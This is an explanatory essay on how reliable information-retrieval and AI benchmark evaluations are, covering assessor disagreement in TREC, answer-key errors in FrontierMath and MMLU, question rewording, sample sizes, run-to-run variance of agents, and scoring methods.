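Lesk and Salton published an early study of this kind in 1968, and Burgin published another in 1992. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), which repeats the experiment on a modern collection, gives an overlap of 0.30 for Lesk and Salton's assessors and 0.49 for Burgin's. An overlap of 0.49 means that the assessors agreed on only about half of the documents that any of them thought relevant. In both studies, the search systems still ranked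 in the same order when the researchers switched from one set of judgements to another.

Voorhees checked whether the result also held for TREC's larger, pooled collections and presented the experiment at a conference in 1998. The journal version is *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000).

TREC normally has one assessor judge all the pooled documents for a topic. For each of 48 TREC-4 topics, Voorhees had two more assessors judge a sample of up to 200 documents that the original assessor had marked relevant and 200 that assessor had marked not relevant. Parry and colleagues calculated the overlap as 0.36.

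With three opinions on each of 48 topics, Voorhees could build 3^48 different answer keys, or about 80 billion trillion, by using either the original assessor or one of the new ones for each topic. NIST might have ended up with any of these keys if it had assigned its assessors differently. Voorhees ranked the TREC-4 runs by mean average precision with a sample of the keys. She also tried a generous key, which counted a document as relevant if any assessor had marked it relevant, and a strict one, which required all three to agree.

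The scores changed with the answer key, but the order of the systems barely changed. Parry and colleagues put Voorhees's average tau at 0.890, so about 19 in 20 pairs of systems kept their order. Voorhees got similar results with other topics, measures and groups of assessors, and when a group agreed on the judgements. She concluded that test collections compare systems reliably even though relevance is a matter of opinion.

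### Why the order survives

The same thing can happen in an AI benchmark whose answer key contains mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Model A can solve 90 of them, and model B can solve 80 of those 90. The answer key is wrong for 20 of the 100 tasks and rejects correct answers to them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can really solve | 90 | 80 |
| Expected score if the 20 faulty keys fall at random | 72 | 64 |
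| Score if the faulty keys cover all ten tasks that only A can solve, and ten that both can | 70 | 70 |

When the faults fall at random, each model loses about a fifth of its successes. In general, if a share e of the keys reject correct answers at random and no key accepts a wrong one, then

expected score = true score × (1 − e)

A stays ahead, as in the earlier example with ten faulty keys, but its score is 18 points too low. Its lead also shrinks from ten points to eight, so the lead is a little harder to detect.

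The tie in the last row occurs only if all ten tasks that only A can solve have faulty keys. If the 20 faulty tasks were chosen at random, this would happen about once in 94 million tries. Anyone who found such a pattern should therefore look for a cause. Perhaps few people could check the tasks that only A can solve, or perhaps A writes its answers in a format that the marking program doesn't recognise.

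The formula also limits how high a model can score by answering correctly. If a fifth of the keys reject correct answers, a model that solves every problem scores 80%. A model that scores 95% must be matching some of the faulty keys, and the simplest explanation is that it has seen them.

Disagreement between IR assessors behaves much like random error, partly because of how TREC organises the work. Different topics go to different assessors, so one person's strictness on topic 12 may offset another's generosity on topic 30. Assessors also receive the pooled documents in order of identification number, which hides how highly each system ranked them. An assessor with unusual judgements will still help some systems and hurt others on a given topic, but is unlikely to favour the same system repeatedly.

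### Repeating the experiment on neural systems

Parry and colleagues had reason to doubt that the old result still held. TREC-4's assessors read full news stories and gave yes-or-no judgements. For some newer collections, assessors read short passages, choose among several grades of relevance, and see only the searcher's query, without a paragraph explaining what the searcher wanted. Researchers have also tuned systems on the same few collections for years, so the best systems may now be tuned to the preferences of particular assessors.

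The researchers chose the passage collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which has 43 topics, passages of about 30 words, and four grades from non-relevant to perfectly relevant. Eight IR academics judged the passages, two per topic. They judged every passage that the original assessor had graded above non-relevant, plus a sample of those graded non-relevant, and each academic made an average of 1,125 judgements. They knew that somebody had judged the passages before but couldn't see the grades.

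Each academic also wrote down what they thought the searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one imagined a sibling of someone with cerebral palsy who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader in a medical setting who already knew the terms and wanted only the specific types. The second academic rejected almost every passage. Another query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could have been about the phrase or the film.

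The overlap was 0.15, less than half of Voorhees's figure, but the finer grading scale seems to explain most of the drop. Judgments counted as agreeing only if all three people (the original assessor and two academics) chose the same one of four grades. When the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48, roughly what Voorhees had seen.

Assessors still disagreed when they had a written description of what the searcher wanted. Parry and colleagues took three queries, on which agreement had been low, middling and high, and had the assessors judge them again using fixed descriptions of the searcher's purpose. Agreement on the hardest query was still far lower than on the other two. The researchers suspect that the main difficulty is the wording of the query itself.

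The rankings were about as stable as in the 1990s. Tau was 0.897 when the keys mixed the original assessor's judgements with those of the new assessors, and 0.879 when the keys used only the new assessors' judgements. These values mean that 5% or 6% of pairs changed order.

#### The systems that moved

Some changes were larger than that average. Parry and colleagues drew 10,000 keys and counted how often each pair of systems swapped places. If A beats B on 9,000 keys and loses on 1,000, the pair has a swap probability of 0.1. The highest possible value is 0.5. Frequent swaps are expected between systems with nearly equal scores, but some pairs swapped often despite a large difference in score. These pairs tended to include one system built on a large language model and one smaller neural system.

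Systems that only match words mostly kept their ranks, while those built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. GPT-4o dropped significantly when the researchers used it to reorder results from BM25, an old word-matching formula, but its rank changed less when it reordered a neural system's results. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained to imitate larger ones, often moved up.

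Parry and colleagues suspect that years of tuning have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. The pattern is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. They also offer another plausible explanation for GPT-4o's trouble with BM25. Models that read a whole list at once are sensitive to the order of the passages, and BM25 puts fewer of the good ones first. RankZephyr's training specifically counteracted this weakness, which would explain why it did better.

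A tau of nearly 0.9 is good enough for choosing a search technique, but it may not be good enough for telling whether the newest system has really beaten the previous best, because the leading systems were among those that moved most in the rankings.

#### How well a person would score

Parry and colleagues also treated the academics as if they were a search system. They sorted the passages for each topic by the average of the two new grades and scored the resulting list against the original judgements. Its nDCG@10 (nDCG counting only the first ten results) was 0.81, plus or minus about 0.05. Sorting by the higher of the two grades gave 0.79, and sorting by the lower gave 0.76.

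The academics had read the passages carefully, so their lists scored below 1.0 largely because they disagreed with the original assessor about which passages were relevant. Parry and colleagues therefore regard about 0.81 as a reasonable upper limit, and suggest that a system scoring higher may be fitted to the original assessor's preferences. The best search systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80 on this collection.

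This warning is useful, but a system could legitimately exceed 0.81, just as the averaged opinions of ten people might predict the original assessor better than those of two. The comparison also covers only the top ten results. Within the first 100, the academics' averaged grades captured 86% of the relevant passages and the leading systems captured about 67%, so the systems hadn't caught up with people there.

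The ceiling makes absolute scores hard to interpret. A system that scores 0.80 may already be as good as this test can show, so the remaining 0.20 may not be room for improvement. Two systems that score 0.79 and 0.80 might differ only in how closely their results match one assessor's tastes.

### Errors with a cause

All these experiments used competent assessors who did their best. Researchers became more worried about marking errors when they began to hire anonymous online workers, who may be tired, careless or rushed. In *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, Carterette and Soboroff (2010) studied what happens when some assessors make large and systematic errors. They used TREC's Million Query track, which spread a limited number of judgements over many topics. Averages were robust, but the errors could have a large effect on the ranking of systems.

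Carterette and Soboroff simulated assessors who made different kinds of errors, and those who marked too many documents relevant did more damage than those who marked too few. Most documents in a pool are not relevant, so a generous assessor has far more chances to make mistakes. In a pool of 1,000 documents with 50 relevant ones, an assessor who wrongly accepts 10% of the irrelevant documents adds 95 of them to the answer key, almost twice the number of relevant ones. An assessor who wrongly rejects 10% of the relevant documents loses only five.

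Good models get most answers right on many AI benchmarks, so the case for strict marking in information retrieval does not carry over to them. If 800 of a model's 1,000 answers are correct, a marker who wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones makes 80 errors, while one who wrongly accepts 10% of the incorrect ones makes 20.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a small real example in January 2026 in the hardest part of FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the marking program for one problem was faulty. When Epoch marked the old answers again, the models that had solved the problem were GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, all from OpenAI. This part of the benchmark had about 50 problems, so the fault had lowered each of these models' scores by about two percentage points without affecting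 other companies' models.

There is no reason to think anyone intended this. An error on a very hard problem can only hurt the few models able to solve it, and at the time, all of those models came from one company. The tie between models A and B in the example could begin this way, although that example involved ten problems and this is only one.

Epoch also corrected the wording of a second problem. To limit the work, it reran only models that had scored above 10%, and GPT-5.2 Pro and one other version of GPT-5.2 solved the problem. The shortcut was sensible, because a model with a low score probably couldn't have solved it. But only the stronger models had a chance to gain a point from the correction.

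### Rewording the questions

A benchmark's author also makes an arbitrary choice about how to word each question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to computer science. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reword each question five times, and kept the answer key and the order of the answer options the same. They then tested 34 models on all the versions.

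The versions of each question were supposed to ask the same thing, but on average the models gave at least two different answers across versions for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

To see how this affected scores, Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 random versions of each benchmark, using either the original wording or one of the five rewrites for each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on these mixed versions, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. But the ranking of models hardly changed, with tau above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

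Voorhees found the same pattern when she changed the assessors. The ranking held while the scores changed, and here the scores mostly fell. A developer who reported the scores on the original questions would have correctly shown which model was better but overstated how well it answers such questions when other people word them.

Tau was high partly because the models differed so much in ability. Their average accuracy ranged from 87% down to 24%, which is about what guessing would achieve with four options. The bottom five models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as they would if they picked the same option number every time. Such models stay at the bottom whatever the wording of the questions. The top four were within three points of one another, and a company choosing among them would learn little from a tau calculated over all 34. Those 34 models form 561 pairs, so 28 pairs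 could change order and tau would still be 0.9.

The fall in accuracy may have come partly from rewrites that changed a question's meaning or made it harder to follow. Lunardi and colleagues argue against this, partly because the first and fifth rewrites gave the same average accuracy, 54%. That suggests the fifth rewrite was no worse than the first, but both could have been worse than the original. They plan to have people check the rewrites. GPT-4o mini was also one of the 34 models tested, and it may have had an advantage on questions it had rewritten.

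### Differences of opinion and plain mistakes

So far, "the key might have been different" has covered two situations that call for different responses. The academics who disagreed about cerebral palsy both had reasonable ideas of who was asking, and no evidence could show that either was wrong, because the query doesn't identify the searcher. But if the key to a mathematics problem gives 12 and the correct answer is 14, the key is wrong, and its author would presumably admit this after seeing the proof.

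When assessors have a real difference of opinion, there may be no single true score. A search system may be excellent for a patient's worried sibling and poor for a doctor. An evaluator can say whose needs the answer key represents, or score the system separately under each assessor's judgements and report the range. A majority vote gives a tidier key, but it records what most assessors prefer, and those in the minority aren't mistaken. AI benchmarks that score essays or advice have the same problem.

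When the answer key is simply wrong, a true score exists but the benchmark has failed to measure it. Voorhees's experiments dealt mainly with differences of opinion, so someone has to check an AI benchmark's answers to find out how many are plainly wrong and whether those mistakes are random.

Researchers are still finding mistakes in MMLU, which dates from 2020. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. Among 69 disputed questions, they found that the answer key was wrong on 63 and the models' shared answer was right on 61.

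Those 63 mistakes are just over 1% of the questions tested, but the method misses errors that come from a misconception the models share with the person who wrote the key. Agreement among models is a good way to choose which questions to check first, but it doesn't show that the other answers are correct.

#### The audit of FrontierMath

FrontierMath seemed much less likely to contain mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and the hardest take several days. Grading leaves little room for opinion, because the model submits a short program that returns its answer and a computer checks that answer.

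In May 2026, however, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked the problems thoroughly, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of them (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (the hardest) |
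|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |

The errors that the review caught were no more common in Tier 4, the hardest problems, than in the others. Tier 4 problems were much harder to repair, though, and Epoch removed 14% of them, compared with under 2% of the others. The similar error rates are mildly reassuring about comparisons between models, because they suggest that errors weren't concentrated in the problems that only the best models could solve. But a wrong answer key on a Tier 4 problem still lowers the scores of only the few models that can solve it.

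Epoch has since started to audit other organisations' benchmarks too, in a project called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026) announced it in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

### Why a stable ranking can't support an absolute claim

Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how much of the benchmark was beyond the models of the day. Models had solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch judged that less than 70% were within reach, which left about 30%. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but assumed 10% to be safe. It subtracted these from the 30% and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models.

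This reasoning was careful and allowed for five times the known error rate, but the true rate was at least four times that allowance. If 42% of the problems had errors, those errors could have accounted for the entire 30% that seemed too hard, leaving no evidence that any problem without errors was too hard.

If the May figure meant that correct answers were marked wrong on a third of the problems, a flawless mathematician would have scored about 67%, close to the limit that Epoch had attributed to the models' ability. This may be a coincidence, since some errors probably fell on problems that models had already "solved", and not every error makes a correct answer fail. Still, nobody could have told from the scores alone whether the limit came from the models or the answer key.

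Comparing rankings wouldn't have helped either. A tau of 0.95 between the rankings from the old and new keys would show that the errors had affected the models similarly. But the scores could all be right or all be 30 points too low, because tau depends only on their order.

A claim about a model's absolute score needs an estimate of how many answer keys are wrong. If a share e of the keys may be wrong, and the direction of the errors is unknown, the true score could be as much as e above or below the reported one. With 2% of the keys in doubt, a reported score of 60% could reflect a true score anywhere from 58% to 62%. With 42% in doubt, the range is 18% to 100%. These ranges are worst cases, and an evaluator who knows what kinds of errors the keys contain can usually narrow them.

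The calculation matters most when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a system is safe to use. A developer arguing that a model lacks a dangerous skill needs the top of the range to be below the danger level.

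## How many questions a reliable comparison needs

Even with a perfect answer key, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be chosen, and a different set might have put a different system on top. Adding questions makes such a change in ranking less likely, but it does not correct systematic marking errors.

### Why fifty topics became the standard

When Bodoff and Li broke down the variation in TREC scores, they found that differences between topics were the largest source, larger than differences between systems. The order of the systems can also change from topic to topic, because systems have different strengths. One that adds related words to each query may do very well on "foreign textile imports" and badly on a topic about a person with a common name. If a hard topic lowered every system's score by the same amount, one topic would be enough to rank them. Because it doesn't,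 a short test may misrank systems if it happens to contain mostly topics that suit one of them.

*A few good topics* quotes advice from Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen in 1976 that fewer than 75 requests (topics) "are of little use", that 250 are usually acceptable, and that 1,000 are sometimes needed. TREC used 50 a year, mainly because judging documents is expensive.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees (2000) tested how many queries a reliable comparison needs. They used 50 topics for which people had written 21 sets of queries, and compared the same search methods on each set. If method A beat method B on most of the sets, they counted each win for B as an error. They concluded that a good experiment needs at least 25 queries and that 50 is better.

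The number of questions needed also depends on the measure. On average, precision in the top 30 results had about twice the error rate of average precision. Precision in the top 30 ignores the order of those results and everything below them, so each topic provides less information. Buckley and Voorhees advised researchers who look only at the top ten to use many more than 50 queries or to require a very large difference between systems. *Evaluation Effort, Reliability and Reusability in XML* describes the same weakness in tests of structured document search.

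In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) compared two systems on one set of topics, compared them again on a separate set of the same size, and counted how often the winner changed, which they called the error rate. They had only 50 topics, so they measured error rates for sets of up to 25 and extrapolated to larger sets. The rates were higher than they had expected.

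These experiments test only consistency. Sanderson points out that a measure that ranked systems alphabetically by name would pass them all perfectly.

### More questions or better answers

Assessors have limited time, so more topics usually means fewer judgements for each. Sanderson and Zobel estimated in 2005 that judging 50 topics to a pool depth of 100 would take as much work as judging between 357 and 454 topics to a depth of 10. The shallow pools would probably also yield more relevant documents in total, because relevant documents are most common near the top of the lists.

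Precision in the top ten is noisier than mean average precision on the same topics, but they calculated that it takes only 11% to 14% of the judging effort. It therefore gives a more stable ranking for equal effort. In a later test on 1,755 topics from TREC's Million Query track, Carterette and colleagues found that about 250 topics with 20 judgements each was the best use of judging effort.

Voorhees objected that shallow pools might be less fair to later systems, but Carterette found that collections built from them were more reusable than people had feared.

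AI researchers face a similar choice when they pay people to label test data. They often ask several people to label each item and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, buying one label each for more items is a better way to find the better of two classifiers (programs that sort items, here into two categories). For smaller budgets, a numerical search through nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception.

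If each label is right with probability q, labeling errors shrink the better classifier's measured lead to 2q − 1 times its true size, which is 60% when labels are right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time and preserves 79% of the lead, making the measured lead 1.32 times as large as with single labels. Spending the same money on three times as many items, with one label each, leaves the lead at 60% but divides the random error by √3, or 1.73, which is a bigger improvement. In this model, three votes can never enlarge the measured lead by more than a factor of 1.5, which is still less than 1.73.

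Dorner and Hardt list exceptions to their result, and several apply to frontier AI benchmarks. The result concerns ranking. Wrong labels limit absolute scores however many items are added, so measuring those scores accurately requires better labels. The result also assumes that new items cost almost nothing apart from their labels. That is reasonable for photographs, but a FrontierMath problem takes an expert a long time to write, and paying a second expert to check it may cost little by comparison. Finally, the advice can fail if the label errors favour the worse classifier.

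### Working out whether a lead is real

Suppose two models attempt the same 500 tasks. Model A alone solves 25 of them, model B alone solves 15, and they get the same result on the other 460. Model A leads by ten tasks, or two percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each task. Call this difference d. It is 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the average difference, is

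SE = √[ sum of (d − average d)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

The 40 tasks on which the models disagree each contribute about 1 to the sum, which comes to 39.8. Dividing this by 500 × 499 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0126, or about 1.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, so A's true lead could be anywhere from −0.5 to 4.5 points, and the test doesn't show which model is better. If the two were equally good, the 40 disagreements would be like 40 coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time.

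Someone who knew only the two overall scores would have to treat them as if they came from separate tests, and combine their standard errors:

SE = √(SE of A² + SE of B²)

If A scored 81% and B scored 79%, the unpaired figure is 2.5 points. If they scored 51% and 49%, it is 3.2. The paired figure is 1.3 in both cases, because tasks on which the models agree cancel out. The extra precision requires only publishing the result for each task, which developers often don't do.

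The same reasoning shows how large a benchmark should be. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, using the conventional 5% limit on false alarms:

n = 7.85 × (variance of d) / (difference)²

In the example, the variance of d is 0.08, so reliably detecting a two-point lead would take about 1,560 tasks. With 500 tasks, evaluators could reliably detect only leads of about 3.5 points or more, and with 100 tasks, only leads of about 8 points or more. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that leading benchmarks for AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and that one of them, Terminal-Bench, has fewer than 100.

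A small sample can still support some absolute claims. Wang observes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. But we would learn almost nothing if the model failed, since everyone expected it to.

Leaderboards also compare many models at once, which makes false differences more likely. Six models form 15 pairs, and 20 models form 190. If all 20 were equally good, about ten pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and concluded that claims that one model beats another are reliable only if the analysis pairs the models' results on each question and allows for the number of comparisons.

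### Questions that come in groups

These formulas treat the questions as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so the tenth question about that passage adds less information than a question about a new passage.

Miller corrects for this by adding a term for how much the scores within each group move together. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction tripled the standard error for DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The correction nearly doubled the error for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It raised the error by only a tenth for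 RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school exams.

Coding benchmarks may have the same problem when many tasks come from one software project. Adding 50 more tasks from a project already in the benchmark would not make the scores much more reliable.

### The same agent, run twice

A search engine usually returns the same list for the same query, but an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools, may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

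In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two sets of tools and two settings for the randomness of the model's output, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

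Runs still differed with the randomness set to zero, because small numerical differences in how computers run the model can change a word. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Miller advises against lowering the randomness just to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the uncertainty.

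The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. If one agent leads another by two points on single runs, two runs of the same agent could differ by that much. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36.

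The three models in that experiment were well behind the frontier, but the results of more recent models also vary between runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. The 14 matters most when deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised, while the 47 matters for assessing misuse, because an attacker can try again.

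An average score can stay steady across runs even when results on individual questions change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test cases. The model always passed 15 of them, always failed one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score still had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, because successes on some cases offset failures on others. The study used a mid-range model to expose this variation, so models that solve nearly all or almost none of the cases would probably vary less.

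#### What repeated runs can and can't fix

Repeating the runs reduces only the part of the error that comes from the model. If each of n questions gets K attempts, then

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between attempts / K) / n

Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of answering each question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100%. Two attempts per question cut the variance by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires new questions.

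Pairing, or comparing two models question by question, makes repeated attempts more useful. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the variation between questions and leaves mostly the variation between attempts, which averaging reduces. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that most of the remaining variation was usually between attempts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model scoring about 50% would need an 11-point lead to pass the usual significance test without pairing or averaging. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated attempts as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

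Nine runs on the same 500 tasks can show that one agent is better at those tasks, but not that it would be better at another 500 of the same kind. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published error bars for this reason, because they include only the variation between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an extreme design, with 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task. This design works well for studying how much an agent varies, but one task is weak evidence of which agent is better at coding.

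### Splitting up the error

Generalisability theory is a set of methods from educational testing for separating several sources of error, as Brennan explains in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*. For a search test, it divides the variation in scores into parts due to systems, topics, and the interaction between them, meaning that some systems do better on some topics. The interaction part also includes any leftover random error.

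If S, T and I are these variances and n is the number of topics, the reliability of a ranking is S / (S + I/n), and the reliability of absolute scores is S / (S + (T + I)/n). Both run from 0 to 1. The topic variance T appears only in the second formula because a hard set of topics lowers every system's score together, which makes the systems look worse than they are without changing their ranking.

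For illustration, suppose the variances are in the ratio S = 1, T = 5 and I = 4.

| Number of topics | Reliability of the ranking | Reliability of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 113 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The absolute scores need 113 topics to be as reliable as the ranking is with 50. IR's rule of 50 topics came from experiments on rankings, so an AI evaluator can't assume that 50 tasks are enough to tell whether a model is above a threshold.

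*Test theory for evaluating reliability of IR test collections* points out that researchers can also predict the reliability of a planned test from its numbers of queries and assessors. To do so, they need variance estimates from earlier tests or a trial. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends a small pilot that varies the questions, the wording of the instructions and the number of repeats. The evaluator can then spend the remaining budget on whichever source contributes most error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors in typical AI evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

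Some errors don't shrink as the number of questions grows. If the marker is an AI model and favours one system's style, it will favour that style on every question. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only adding different markers reduces this error, and calls running more questions "futile" against it.

Like tau, the reliability figure looks better when the systems differ widely in ability, because that makes S large. An estimate of S based on six systems will be rough even if each system answered 10,000 questions.

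### Shorter tests

If some topics are more informative than others, a carefully chosen few might replace the full set. *A few good topics* started from this idea and found that some small subsets predicted the full results much better than others of the same size. Roitero and colleagues suggest removing redundancy by grouping similar topics and keeping one or two from each group.

In the 500-task example, the models agreed on 460 tasks, so an evaluator could delete those and still find that A beats B by ten tasks. But on the remaining 40, A scores 62.5% and B scores 37.5%, and these scores don't measure how much of the original benchmark either model can do. A third model might also fail many of the tasks that A and B both solved, and the short test would miss this. As with pooling, the selection depends on which systems already existed.

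Item response theory offers a more principled way to choose. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and often also a discrimination, which describes how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. In a common version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and questions near that difficulty reveal the most about its ability. An evaluator who has estimated question difficulties from earlier models' answers can give a new model a few informative questions and estimate its score on the rest. Polo, Weber and colleagues used this approach in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) to estimate scores on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions from about 100 of them.

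Wang is sceptical, citing two studies in which item response theory did not work well on AI benchmarks. When a model's answers vary a lot between attempts, a few questions can't measure its ability reliably, and a question may look uninformative only because the models happened to get it wrong. The simplest version of item response theory also assumes that one ability explains performance on every question, which is doubtful for a model that is excellent at algebra and poor at reading diagrams.

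Shortened tests may be most useful to developers who keep making small changes to the same agent. *DeltaSelect* (2026) chooses subsets of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, so that developers can compare versions of a coding agent without running every task. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the four published attempts at each task, which captures only the variation between runs. *DeltaSelect* also warns that a subset can track the full score without covering every skill the benchmark tests. Such a subset is acceptable for choosing between two versions of a tool, but not for showing that a model lacks a particular skill.

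### Whether scores can be averaged at all

Every calculation so far has averaged scores across questions, which some IR researchers think is invalid for the field's usual measures. They argue that an average makes sense only if equal differences in score mean equal differences in quality.

Which of two systems does better on average can depend on how the measure spaces the ranks. Reciprocal rank, a measure for searches with one useful answer, is 1 if the first relevant document is at rank 1, 1/2 at rank 2, 1/3 at rank 3, and so on. Suppose system A puts the relevant document at rank 1 for one topic and rank 4 for another, while system B puts it at rank 2 for both. A has the better average reciprocal rank (0.625 against 0.5), but B has the better average rank (2 against 2.5).

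Norbert Fuhr argued in *Some Common Mistakes in IR Evaluation* (2017) that researchers should stop averaging reciprocal ranks, because dropping from first place to second lowers the score as much as dropping from second place to not appearing at all. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr extended the objection to most popular measures, including average precision and nDCG, in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021). They proposed replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones. Doing this to existing results changed about a quarter of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

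Tetsuya Sakai replied to Fuhr's original article that such advice should not become a set of rules for conference organisers and editors to enforce. Alistair Moffat rejected the argument itself in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022). In Moffat's view, a measure scores each ranked list by how useful it is to a searcher, and usefulness can be averaged. The scores don't need to be evenly spaced if something outside the measure justifies their spacing. If most people read only the first result, the large gap between ranks 1 and 2 is correct, and evening it out would make the measure worse.

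Moffat's defence works only where someone can give that outside reason. For example, records of how far down a page people read could justify the spacing of reciprocal rank, but convenience could not.

This dispute largely doesn't affect the share of tasks passed, because that is a count, but it does affect partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Averaging these to 0.45 assumes that completing most of an expense claim is worth most of the credit, even though the employee may not get paid until the claim is finished.

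Composite AI indices, which combine several benchmarks into one number, need an outside reason for their scoring method even more. Suppose model A scores 90 and 30 on two benchmarks, and model B scores 82 and 37. A leads on the plain average, 60 to 59.5. If the index instead gives the best model on each benchmark 100 and scales the other in proportion before averaging, B leads 95.6 to 90.5. Neither method is a mistake, but they weight a point on each benchmark differently, and the scores alone don't show which weighting is right.

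Adding more benchmarks may not settle the ranking of models either. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalisability theory to safety tests of six models under several arrangements of instructions and tools. The interaction between models and benchmarks made up about 59% of the random variation, so a model that did well on one safety benchmark often did comparatively badly on another. The estimated reliability of the overall ranking was only 0.25, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88 because there were so few models. Using 12 benchmarks and eight arrangements would raise the estimate to 0.51.

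An index may still be convenient for a company choosing a general-purpose model, if the company agrees with the weights. The separate scores matter more for a safety threshold, because a model could become much better at hacking and worse at chemistry while its index stayed the same.

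## Keeping test answers away from the system being tested

More questions make a score steadier, but they don't help if the system has already seen the answers. A leaked benchmark can produce the same high score every time, so repeating the test won't reveal the problem. TREC prevents most leakage by having participants submit their results before anyone judges which documents are relevant. Makers of AI benchmarks usually write the answer key first, so they have to keep it away from models that train on much of the public web and can often search the rest during the test.

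### TREC's timetable

NIST's *TREC Lingo*, a guide for newcomers, sets out the yearly cycle. Groups register by March and receive the documents, some training queries and instructions in the spring. They spend the next few months building their systems. The organisers release the test topics only near the end, without judgements, and the groups typically have two or three weeks to submit their runs.

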